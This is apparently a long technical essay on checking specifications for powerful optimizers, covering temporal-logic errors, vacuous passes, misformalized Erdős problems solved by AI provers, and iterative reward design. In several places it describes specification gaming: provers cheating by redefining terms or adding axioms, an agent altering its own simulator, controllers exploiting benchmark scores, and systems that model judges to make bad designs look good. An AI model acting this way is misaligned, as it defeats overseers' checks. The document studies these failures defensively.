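The model is as accurate in the last row as in the first, but the system had more chances to find a design that the model overrates. A margin of 10 might be enough for an engineer who compares ten designs, but it is too small for a system that compares a thousand. Real errors can be worse, because an optimizer can move step by step towards designs that the model overrates, whereas the designs in the table are random draws.

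A second model can reveal the error if the operator does not use it in the search. If its errors are independent of the first model's, its rating of the chosen design will average 100, and the operator will see the gap. Georgiev and colleagues made checks of this kind. For a problem about overlapping triangles, they computed areas with a geometry library and also estimated them by sampling points. For another problem, they tested the finished solutions at more closely spaced points than they had used during the search.

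The check loses much of its value if the system can optimize against it. If the system in the last row of the table chose the design with the highest average of the two predictions, that average would still be about 117. The second model must also make different assumptions from the first. Two programs that use the thin-wall formula will agree about the vessel and both miss the hole.

Building and measuring the design tests unwritten assumptions, but only under the conditions of the test. Thompson planned to evolve his next circuits on about ten nominally identical chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit would score well only if it worked on all of them. He did not consider success certain, because he could not try every combination of conditions. The final measurement should therefore take place somewhere the search was not run. Layzell's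 radio, for example, would have had nothing to amplify in a room without PCs. But a short test cannot reveal slow changes such as rust.

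## Checking a specification before it is used

Whether a specification is right depends only on what the operator meant. Measurements can show whether a vessel is as strong as the model predicted, and a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but neither can show that the operator specified the right thing. Lahiri considers this the main bottleneck in turning intentions into formal conditions, since only the user can settle whether a condition is correct.

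The simplest check is to read the specification and ask whether it describes the right thing. Formal specifications are often short and every symbol has an exact meaning, so many researchers have assumed that people can check them this way. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic, a family of languages for stating how things may change over time. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

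### Reading the rules for a game

Siu and colleagues then ran the test themselves. They used signal temporal logic, whose two main operators are "always" and "eventually", each with a time window. A rule might require a robot to always stay more than one square from an obstacle between steps 0 and 15.

Most of the 62 participants were volunteers from the general public, but some came from research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each case showed a grid with a blue team, a flag and sometimes red players who never moved, along with a specification of how blue could move. To win, blue had to avoid the red players, reach the flag and bring it home. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win. Otherwise, they could answer that no plan could meet it, or that some plan could meet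 it and still lose.

Suppose a specification tells blue to stay more than one square from every red player from step 0 to step 15, to reach the flag between steps 5 and 20, and to be home at step 30. One plan reaches the flag at step 12 and walks home safely. Another bumps into a red player at step 16. Both plans meet the specification, so blue can follow it and still lose.

Each participant judged 30 of 60 specifications and received a small payment for each correct answer. The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

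Participants accepted most of the valid specifications, but they also accepted most of those that let blue lose, by a large margin in both cases. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. That would be a dangerous habit for an operator, because a system that does not model people has no basis for choosing the winning plan over a losing one that the specification also allows.

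Unfamiliar symbols do not fully explain the low scores. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They liked the English best but scored no higher with it. Longer specifications were not measurably harder either, although even the longest had only 49 symbols.

Training in formal methods helped a little. The rank correlation between familiarity and score was 0.28, and scores varied widely among the 13 participants who counted as familiar. These participants were very confident, and just as confident when wrong, so an expert's confidence in a specification is weak evidence that it is right.

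The result does not transfer directly to professional operators. The participants were all new to the task, most had no training in logic, and a mistake cost them only 67 cents. But their job was easier than an operator's in one respect, because the experimenters told them exactly what counted as success.

### Drawing examples before answering

Siu and colleagues suggested showing readers example plans alongside the specification. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested a more demanding version in which readers had to produce the examples themselves. Each of their 55 participants judged ten specifications in a similar game as valid or invalid. One group only read the specifications. A second group had to draw three winning paths that met the specification before answering "valid", or one losing path that met it before answering "invalid". A third group did the same while a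 program rejected any path that broke the rules.

The groups scored 62%, 66% and 67%, differences small enough to be chance. Guessing would have given 50%, so these scores are not clearly better than the 45% in the first study, which offered three answers to choose from. Drawing made people spend about twice as long on the task.

Without the program's help, 34% of the paths that people drew broke the specification. But even drawing correct paths did not reliably lead to correct answers. When a specification was flawed, people who wrongly accepted it were more likely than those who rejected it to have drawn paths that met it. A specification that allows three winning paths may also allow a fourth that loses. One participant had a better method. They imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, and asked whether the specification would stop it.

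Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference between valid and flawed specifications, so the tendency to accept specifications may depend on how the experimenters set up the task. Adding more readers might not help much. If three readers were each right 65% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right 72% of the time. But the actual readers' errors were not independent. Only 32% of answers to the hardest question were right, so a majority vote on it would usually have been wrong.

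### Common mistakes in writing temporal logic

Operators also make mistakes when they write the formula. The research in *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after a speaker at a colloquium on robot planning made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, and the rest of the audience missed it. Linear temporal logic is like signal temporal logic without the time windows, and describes a sequence of states with "always", "eventually", "next" and "until".

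They asked students and researchers to translate formulas into English and English into formulas.

| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without it, a formula with no other time operator applies only to the first moment. A rule for a gas vessel, "if the pressure is above 2 MPa, the relief valve is open", would then apply only at the moment the system starts. A system could keep the valve shut from the second step onwards and still meet the specification.

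Many people also misread "until". In temporal logic, "The heater is on until the tank is hot" requires that the tank eventually become hot. Half of the first group of students and 9 of the 11 in the later group thought at least one such formula allowed the first condition to continue forever. Some respondents made a third mistake, which matters more for this kind of system. They assumed that anything a formula did not mention would stay the same. Temporal logic does not require this, so an optimizer is free to change anything the formula leaves out.

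Experts made these errors in a later study too. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues collected more than 3,000 responses for *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, some of them from people at a symposium on a version of the logic for finite sequences. The symposium group wrote 34% of their formulas incorrectly, and students new to temporal logic wrote about two-thirds incorrectly. But when the symposium group judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula, they were wrong only 8% of the time.

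This suggests that an operator should check specific cases rather than rely on reading the formula. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes software that could supply such cases. It applies known human mistakes, such as deleting an "always", to a correct formula to produce tempting wrong answers for students. Software can decide whether two formulas in this logic mean the same thing and, if they differ, produce a sequence of events that satisfies one and breaks the other.

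About 254 people had used the tutor by April 2025, and 23% of their 2,261 answers were wrong. These figures don't show whether users improved. An operator could use the same technique without being taught anything. For the relief valve, the program would add the missing "always" and show a sequence that the original formula allows and the corrected one forbids. In that sequence, the pressure rises at step 3 while the valve stays shut. The operator then only has to decide whether that would be acceptable.

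### Testing a specification on known answers

A specification is sound if it accepts every correct solution, and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. Lahiri describes a way to estimate both before anybody has written a program, using inputs whose correct outputs are known. To estimate soundness, the operator checks whether each correct output meets the specification. To estimate completeness, the operator changes each correct output and counts how many changed versions the specification rejects.

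Lahiri gives an example in which GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It had two conditions:

1. If a number is in the result, it is in both lists.
2. No number occurs twice in the result.

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3]. The table shows what happens when someone changes the specification.

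| Result | Original specification | Repaired specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3], the right answer | Accepted | Accepted |
| [2, 3, 1] | Rejected | Rejected |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejected | Rejected |
| [2] | Accepted | Rejected |
| The empty list | Accepted | Rejected |

The original specification is sound, but it catches only two of these four errors. An empty result satisfies it for any pair of lists, because an empty list cannot contain a wrong number or a repeated one. Replacing ==> ("if ... then") in the first condition with <==> ("if and only if") fixes this by also requiring the result to contain every number that is in both lists.

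An operator who noticed only the empty list might instead have added a third condition that the result must not be empty. The result [2] would still pass. The new condition would also make the specification unsound, because the right result for [1, 2] and [3, 4] is the empty list. A soundness test would reveal this only if the operator had included a pair of lists with no elements in common.

A specification that accepts an altered result is not always wrong. The repaired version accepts [3, 2], which is a mistake only if the operator cares about the order. Lahiri therefore measures completeness as a fraction, and someone still has to decide which of the altered results that passed matter.

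Across the whole evaluation, automated tests found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that copying errors had made inconsistent. Richer specifications are harder to test. A condition may cover every number, and a program cannot try them all. Lahiri also reports that current tools struggle with conditions defined in terms of themselves.

The method also works outside software. To test whether the steel vessel's specification is sound, an operator could enter the details of vessels that have served safely for decades. To test whether it is complete, the operator could enter one of them again with a thinner wall or without the thick ring around its opening. A specification based on the thin-wall formula would reject a thin enough wall but accept the vessel without the ring, showing that the formula ignores the opening.

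Lahiri wants the altered outputs to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems actually make. This suits code from a language model, but the operator of a system that does not model people should also try bizarre alterations.

### Rules that hold because nothing triggers them

A design can satisfy its specification for the wrong reason. Suppose a chip designer writes the rule "whenever a unit requests the data bus, it eventually gets it". If no unit on the chip ever makes a request, the chip satisfies the rule and the verification tool reports success. Engineers call this a vacuous pass.

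Engineers at IBM reported in 1997 that typically about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The figure comes from one company's hardware work, and nobody has measured how often this happens in specifications for scientific or engineering tasks.

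To find a vacuous pass, the tool replaces the second half of the rule with something impossible. The rule becomes "whenever a unit requests the data bus, something impossible happens". If the chip still passes, no unit ever requested the bus, and the original rule tested nothing. Hardware companies have often relied on a simpler method, which is to write a separate check that the triggering event can occur.

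The same test can expose a gap in an environment model. Suppose an operator requires that the stress in a vessel stay below 150 MPa whenever the steel is hotter than 60°C, because hot steel is weaker. If the simulator's temperature never exceeds 40°C, the constraint has no effect on the design. Before giving the task to the system, the operator can use a program to search for a simulated state above 60°C. If there is none, either the constraint is unnecessary or the simulator has left out fires and hot summers.

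The opposite fault is a specification that nothing can meet. One example is a vessel with a safety factor of 3 that weighs less than 250 kg per metre. Greenman and colleagues give another. Students who wanted a red light to stay on until it went off often wrote a formula that required the light to be "always on" until it was off, which is impossible if the light is on at the start. An operator can look for such contradictions by asking for any solution. If the search finds none, the specification may be contradictory or the search may be too weak. For some languages, including linear temporal logic, a program can determine whether the specification is contradictory.

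### The cheapest solution that passes

An operator can also ignore the objective and look for the solution that takes the least work while meeting every constraint. For the original common-elements specification, this is a program that returns the empty list without reading its input. For a transit system in which every train must run on time, it is a network with no trains. Knox and colleagues applied a similar idea in their sanity checks for reward functions by comparing a crash halfway through a drive with staying parked.

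This check suits a system that does not model people because it looks for the solutions a strong search would find. The operator also does not need a list of right answers. They only have to recognize that an empty network is useless, which is much easier than finding the missing condition by reading the specification.

The cheapest solution reveals only one way in which the specification is too loose. Asking for the heaviest, fastest or longest-lasting solution may reveal others. Asking for the worst solution would be more direct, but the operator would have to define "worst" for the machine. This is possible in the flag game, where a program can search for a plan that meets the specification and loses. An operator who could define "worst" that clearly for a real task would already have written it into the constraints.

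Hurley and colleagues propose a way to find useful cases without such a definition. Signal temporal logic can measure not only whether a path meets a condition but by how much. If a rule requires a robot to stay at least two metres from an obstacle, a path that comes within 2.01 metres barely passes. A program could generate a varied set of paths that barely pass and show them to the operator, who might notice that some are unacceptable. They leave this for future research, so nobody knows yet whether it would raise the scores in their experiment. Some interactive tools already choose test cases and ask the user about them.

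### Which faults these checks would have caught

The table applies these checks to faults in the vessel, the list program and the Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw.

| Fault | Check that could reveal it | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| The limits on safety factor and weight conflict | Search for any solution | Only the specification |
| The common-elements specification accepts the empty list | Altered outputs, or the cheapest solution | One worked example, or a look at the result |
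| The stress formula ignores the opening in the vessel | Removing the ring from a good design | A description of the design that includes the ring |
| The Airbus's braking logic fails in a fast landing on one gear | Soundness test on past landings | A record of such a landing |
| The specification does not allow for rust | Completeness test on vessels that failed | A record of an old vessel that burst |

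Finding the first two faults takes almost no knowledge of the subject, and a program could search for them. To help find the third, a program could change every item in the design file one at a time and list the changes that the specification does not penalize. Most would be harmless, such as a different colour of paint, but the list would include the ring even if the operator had never thought about openings. The operator would still have to know enough to see that the ring matters and the paint does not.

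The last two work only if someone has seen the failure before. Rust is not an item in the design file, so no alteration would reveal that it is missing. The specification that omits rust has no contradictions or vacuous rules. It accepts the good new vessels in the operator's records and rejects the ones that are too thin. Its cheapest solution, a vessel with a 6 mm wall, looks ordinary.

People have built steel vessels and watched them fail for a long time, so the necessary records exist. An operator who asks for a new kind of material or a molecular machine has no such records. The checks for contradictions and vacuous rules work just as well on those tasks, but no test case will cover a concern that nobody has thought of.

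## Stating mathematical problems for AI provers

Task specifications in pure mathematics have the fewest details for an operator to forget. Theorems do not depend on physical conditions, so the specification needs no environment model, and a proof in a file has no side effects. A program can also check every step of the proof. But the operator still has to state the right theorem, and recent attempts to solve Paul Erdős's problems with AI show how easily that goes wrong.

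Erdős, who died in 1996, posed questions throughout his papers for decades. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on the Erdős Problems website, which listed 1,179 in early 2026. Since late 2025, people have given many of these problems to AI provers, systems that search for proofs.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. The operator writes a statement with the word "sorry" in place of the proof, and the prover must replace "sorry" with a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof against the rules of logic, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine wrote it.

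The check has to withstand a prover that cheats. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of open Erdős problems with such precautions. The prover works in an isolated environment, and only the text of its proof leaves. A program called Comparator then compares the submission with a trusted copy of the problem. It rejects a proof that establishes only a similar statement, redefines a term to make the conjecture trivial, or adds the conclusion as an axiom.

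None of these programs can determine whether the Lean statement matches what the mathematician meant. A statement that doesn't match is called a misformalization. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public library of 7,559 Lean statements, maintained by Google DeepMind, and gives examples of faults that contributors have repaired. One fault was in the definition of a polynomial whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + x + 5.

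| | In Lean | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | `∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)` | For every whole number i, the coefficient of xⁱ in f is odd |
| Repaired | `∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)` | For every i up to the degree of f, the coefficient of xⁱ in f is odd |

In Lean, every polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x. In 3x² + x + 5, the coefficients of x³ and all higher powers are 0. Zero is even, so no polynomial meets the faulty definition. A conjecture that every polynomial of this kind has some property would be vacuously true, like the chip designer's rule about bus requests.

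Other faults arise when a statement omits a convention that human readers supply without thinking. One problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green concerns two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The question is whether some member of the first set plus some member of the second must be composite (not prime). The first Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. If N is 1, both sets can only be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so that version is false. Green meant the question for large N, and the repaired statement includes that condition.

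Problems that ask for a value can also be answered in unintended ways. In Lean, dividing one whole number by another rounds down, so 1/2 is 0. If a statement asks for the value of 1/2 × 2 without fixing the kind of number, a solver can answer 0 by using whole numbers or 1 by using fractions, and Lean accepts either. The library's maintainers now fix the kind of number in advance, but Lean still cannot check whether an answer is informative. A solver asked for the smallest number with some property might reply "the smallest number with that property", which is correct but useless.

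### "A" version and "the" version

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, on Erdős problem 124, and it found a Lean proof. The problem is about which whole numbers can be made by adding powers of given bases. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the powers in order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on, with 1 listed once for each base. Each entry in the list can be used at most once in a sum.

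The three 1s make every number up to 3. Adding the 3 extends this to 6, the 4 extends it to 10, and the 7 to 17. No gap appears as long as each new entry is at most one more than the total of the entries before it. This known criterion makes the problem easy.

In a 1996 paper, Erdős and three colleagues asked a harder question, in which the 1s, and possibly more of the small powers, are removed from the list. Nothing then adds up to 1 or 2, so the question is whether all but finitely many numbers can still be written as sums. This version also needs an extra condition on the bases, because if every base were a multiple of 3, for example, every sum would be too.

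In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), an online discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the statement. Bloom replied that Aristotle had correctly solved a question that Erdős asked in two fairly obscure collections in 1997, but that the proof did not appear to apply to the harder question. He speculated that Erdős had meant to ask the harder question and miswritten it. Alexeev summarized the result as a solution to "a" version of the problem but not "the" version.

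The Lean statement also contained an unintended extra hypothesis. It did no harm, because Aristotle's proof happened not to use it. A proof that used it would have passed the kernel's check but established less than the problem asked for.

Problem 728 was vague from the start. It asks how large a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a! means 1 × 2 × … × a. If a equals n, both products are n! × b!, so the condition holds for every b. Then a + b − n equals b, which can be as large as we like. This answers the question as written, but the answer is uninteresting.

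*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) recounts how people settled on a better question. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Participants in the website's forum agreed that it solved only one interpretation of the problem and counted it as a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had identified as the real problem, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof. The final theorem requires a and b to lie between εn and (1 − ε)n for any fixed ε between 0 and 1/2, which excludes the trivial case above. It shows that a + b − n can then fall between any two constant multiples of log n, for infinitely many choices of a, b and n.

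Nobody could ask Erdős whether he intended this reading, so forum members inferred it from what would make the question worth asking. A system designed not to model people lacks that skill.

A prover that also writes the final statement can choose one it can prove, so a person wrote the final statement for problem 367 by hand to guard against exploits. A statement written before anyone knew the answer is even safer. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about systems of polynomials, which he said he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The DeepMind library already contained a statement of the conjecture, and a formal proof confirmed the counterexample against that statement.

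### How often the answer fits the question

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini, on the 700 problems that the website still listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that the agent's own checking step left 212 answers that might be correct. Mathematicians set aside 12 of these as ambiguous and graded the other 200.

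| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but on an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct on the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Aletheia wrote its proofs in mathematical English. If it had written them in Lean, the kernel would have rejected the 137 wrong ones. It would have accepted the other 63 if the formal statements had matched Aletheia's interpretations of the problems, but 50 of those (79%) answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask.

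Most of the misreadings came from terms with more than one accepted meaning, because nobody had given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's website. Mistakes on the website or in Erdős's own papers had made other problems too easy. Deciding whether a solution addressed the intended problem, and whether it was already in the literature, took the mathematicians longer than checking the proofs. Of the 13 useful answers, 8 were already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work on formal mathematics, rightly warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, since the 13 include these 8 and some of the 700 were not really open.

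Erdős himself left a condition out of problem 75 when he stated it in a paper, and the website copied his question accurately. A graph is a set of points, some of which are linked, and its chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to give every two linked points different colours. The stronger form of the problem asks for a graph that has chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, and in which any n points include a fixed share with no links among them. Aletheia's graph met these conditions, although the mathematicians had to repair a step in the argument. But it had more than ℵ₁ points, and experts the team consulted explained that it should have exactly ℵ₁, which was the missing condition.

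Contributors to the DeepMind library of statements written in Lean have fixed 291 misformalizations. In 252 (87%), the English was clear but the person or program translating it made a mistake, such as dropping a hypothesis or misjudging how Lean treats zero. In another 23, the source had left a convention unstated. Fifteen problems had changed as people repeated them in the literature. The remaining case, problem 728, was attributed to a mathematical error in the source.

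These counts cover only the faults that somebody found. An audit of 100 statements from the library found 14 unfaithful to the original, a number that *Formal Conjectures* calls a lower bound. Half of the 100 were textbook results or simple tests of definitions, which are usually easier to state than research problems, so the rate for research problems may be higher. Of the 14 unfaithful statements, seven were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

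A few statements that are trivial by mistake can make up a large share of what a prover proves, because it is much more likely to succeed on them. Suppose that 30 statements in a library of 1,000 are trivial by mistake, and that a prover solves all of these and 3% of the other 970. It will prove about 59 statements, just over half of them trivial. A weaker prover that solves the trivial statements and 0.3% of the rest will prove about 33, of which 30 are trivial. The library's maintainers regularly run provers on their statements, and report that inspecting the results by hand mainly turns up misformalizations.

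Adamczewski, who works at the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom worked more carefully and with fewer problems. Bloom chose 65 problems from a set of 652 open ones, and these became 68 Lean conjectures because some have more than one part. Fifty of the statements came from the DeepMind library. Where the library had several statements of the same problem, Bloom picked the one that represented the problem best. An automatic pipeline translated the remaining 18, and he reviewed each translation against the original.

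Adamczewski and Bloom report no errors in the 68 statements, which is weaker evidence than an audit by outsiders. They don't say how many drafts Bloom had to correct, so their report gives no error rate for the translation. The AI runs are a further test of the statements. In the main run, with one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300 each, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and four other models settled none. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra settled five, and Bloom's summaries treat all five as real solutions. Astra failed on 56 of the others in 172 completed attempts. If a mistake had made one of those 56 statements trivial, Astra would probably have settled it. But its failures are only weak evidence against subtle mistakes that leave a statement hard.

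Mathematics problems outside Lean may not be any more reliable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems in an older benchmark, which asks for final answers rather than formal proofs. That figure covers errors in general, so it is not directly comparable with the audit.

### Decisions that no checker makes

Some problems have several reasonable formal versions with different answers. Problem 741 uses the word "density", which means the share of the whole numbers that belong to a set. Mathematicians measure it by taking the share among the numbers up to N and letting N grow, but the share may never settle. A formal version can require that it settle, or can use the highest or the lowest level that it keeps returning to. For one part of the problem, an AI agent disproved the first version and proved the second. The third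 is still open, although the website marks the problem as solved.

When a problem contained several candidate questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured its "spirit", which was usually the hardest. He calls his selection personal and subjective, and expects any other mathematician would have made a different list. Seven of his choices concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), a favourite topic of both Bloom and Erdős.

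A benchmark's format also affects how problems are stated. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. A prover in this benchmark can only prove or disprove a statement, so the benchmark states the problem as three conjectures, one for each number. Proving one would immediately disprove the other two, so a system could score three points for one discovery.

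A proof can also satisfy the problem statement and still lack something mathematicians want. Astra disproved the conjecture in Erdős's problem 1 by showing that certain sets of numbers exist, but its argument doesn't indicate how large those sets must be. Bloom thinks a little more work would probably supply this. The benchmark gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous unsolved problem, although mathematicians would often regard that as a final answer. An accepted proof may also be of little interest. Five of Aletheia's 13 useful answers seemed to be new, but Feng and colleagues' experts judged that none of the five would make a research paper by itself.

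Mathematicians have to decide which version of a problem deserves attention and which answers are too trivial to count, and they often rule out a trivial answer only after someone finds it. The condition on a and b in problem 728 is a value judgment written as an inequality. The minimum safety factor of a steel vessel is a similar judgment, but engineers set it to protect people, while the forum wanted to keep the question interesting.

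### What carries over to engineering

Aristotle, Aletheia and Astra all rely on language models that learned from human writing, so their successes are little evidence of how well a system that does not model people would prove theorems. The evidence about problem statements applies better, because the kernel checks every prover's work in the same way. A prover that did not model people and received only the Lean text would have no English to misread. When Barreto told GPT-5.2 Pro which version of a problem people wanted, it produced an argument for that version, and a prover without a model of people could not do this.

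Like the mathematicians, engineers can write the specification before they see any solution and keep it where the system cannot change it. Adamczewski and Bloom's setup would stop the imaginary agent that altered its own simulator, as long as the trusted copy of the simulator ran elsewhere. Engineers can also store solved cases beside the open task. The DeepMind library has more than 2,000 small test statements whose answers are known, and if a prover disproves one of them, a definition is probably wrong.

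Mathematicians' suspicion of easy answers is harder to copy in other fields. Buzzard remarked that the proof for problem 124 was very short, and that most interesting problems are unlikely to have very short solutions. His remark relies on a rough sense of how hard an open problem should be. An engineer who asks for the lightest vessel has no similar expectation that would make a light design surprising.

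Mistakes in a specification also do less harm in mathematics. Aristotle still proved a true theorem for problem 124, and Bloom can keep the harder question open on his website. An error in a vessel's specification may be discovered only once the vessel is in service and people are standing near it.

The largest difference is the audience. Within about two days of Barreto's announcement, forum participants had judged his first result, said which version they wanted proved, and seen a proof of it. One participant then searched the literature for earlier solutions. A company's specification for a new material may have only two or three readers, all of whom worked on it. Publishing more specifications would help, and so would paying outsiders to look for overly easy answers that a specification allows.

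Flaws in a problem statement can go unnoticed even when the problem gets public attention. The easier version of problem 124 had been in print for 28 years before Aristotle showed how little it required. The first example problem that Epoch AI published for its older benchmark contained a formula that made no sense. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes the mistake, which apparently nobody had reported before and which the problem's author confirmed.

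## Running the system, judging its output and revising the specification

Erdős problem 728 got its final wording only after a prover had answered an easier version of it. Operators in other fields can also start with an incomplete specification, run the system, repair the specification based on the result and run the system again. On this view, nobody has to remember everything at the start, because bad results will show what is missing. Most people who write reward functions already work this way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual loop as proposing a reward, training a system on it, evaluating the behaviour and revising the reward.

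Revising the specification after seeing the output is reasonable when the output is only a design, its faults show up before anyone uses it, and the operator can recover from a mistake. A pressure vessel that exists only on paper hurts nobody, and a prototype filled with water at high pressure will stretch at the opening if the reinforcing ring is missing. Rust, however, will not show up on paper or in the water test. A firm can also scrap a prototype, but a city cannot move a metro tunnel once it is built.

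### Updating the objective at intervals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a fixed objective that leaves something out can make the world worse. They also studied a case in which a person checks at regular intervals how the world has changed so far, and then keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the robot off.

Checks alone do not guarantee a good outcome. Before the first one, the robot might destroy most of a service's content diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, so the person's best guaranteed result comes from switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only as far as it must to raise a mentioned one. The person must also name the attributes that currently matter most, and the robot must change the world slowly enough that these are still the right ones at the next check.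 It must not interfere with the updates either. Under these conditions, anything the robot does between checks that raises the objective also raises true value.

The attributes that matter most are those with the highest sensitivity, which is the true value gained by raising an attribute slightly, divided by the amount of the shared resource this uses. In the recommendation service, where the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, an attribute at 3 has a sensitivity of 0.167 and one at 6.40 has 0.078. The designers who started with low revenue and engagement were therefore right to name those two. Their mistake was to keep the objective after all four attributes had reached 5, where true value is at its maximum of 20.

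The guarantee ends sooner if too many attributes tie. Suppose revenue, engagement and diversity all start at 3, well-being starts at 8.54, and the objective can include only two attributes. If the designers choose revenue and engagement, the robot may raise them by lowering well-being, which increases true value. But it may also lower diversity, which is just as scarce as they are. Lowering diversity to 2 reduces true value from 17.54 to 17.33.

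Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell solve this by combining updates with a ban on side effects. At each check, the person names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot finds the best balance between them while holding everything else constant. They prove that this process converges to the best possible state, which takes three rounds in the example.

| Attributes named | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
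|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8.54 | 17.54 |
| Revenue and well-being | 6.40 | 3 | 3 | 6.40 | 18.81 |
| Engagement and well-being | 6.40 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 19.40 |
| Diversity and revenue | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

At every check, the person in this model must know the level of all four attributes and what each is worth. But well-being is no easier to measure at a check than it was when the designers left it out of the objective. Updating helps when the objective is too short to include everything the person can observe, but not when an attribute is missing because nobody is measuring it.

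### Judging a design whose maker does not know the judge

Inspecting a system's output may work better when the system does not model people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine running an AI system in a sandbox to design mass transit for a new city. The operators give it data on an invented city, then on more outlandish ones. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting metrics and arguments. The operators must then decide whether to run the system on the real city and build what it proposes.

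Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the transit designs more if the system had no human model. The operators want a good transit system, but they judge the designs by whether they look good. A system that models what looks good to people can optimize for that, and a bad design that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one. A system that models only transit cannot do this. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a student's score reflects what they know if they study the material, but increasingly reflects skill at exams if they study past papers.

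The argument is weaker for transit than for a vessel or a protein, because the environment model for transit has to predict where people will travel. It still partly holds, since knowing which train a commuter will take is different from knowing what a planner will overlook in a report, but the two kinds of knowledge overlap.

A judge can still miss things in a system's output when the system has no model of the judge, and the experiments in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* show how much. Language models wrote reward functions for simulated robots and revised them over several rounds, and two of the researchers then rated videos of the trained robots. The language models had learned from human text, but the robots' controllers had learned from a simulator and a score, so they had no model of whoever would watch the videos.

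Raters' judgments of whether a robot had completed the task correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 for robot arms that press buttons and open drawers, but at only 0.36 for robots that care for a patient and 0.26 for humanoid robots. One robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kg, and contact force is hard to see in a video.

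The benchmark's scores were not a reliable standard either. Of 67 humanoid controllers, nine earned more than 75% of the available score for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple scripts that earned similar scores by hopping backwards or rocking in place. The low correlations therefore reflect errors in both the raters' judgments and the benchmark, and the study had only two raters. The practical lesson for operators is to measure force, temperature or wall thickness directly wherever a good-looking result could hide a problem with them.

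### What repeated inspection lets through

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that leaving out human models does not remove the problem altogether. When operators reject a design, debug the system and try again, the process favours designs that pass inspection, even if the system does not model the inspectors. They call this "outer-loop optimisation" and consider it weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges. Their view holds at least for an operator who rejects nineteen designs and accepts the twentieth. That inspection selects one design in twenty, while a training process that scores a million designs by predicted approval selects one in a million.

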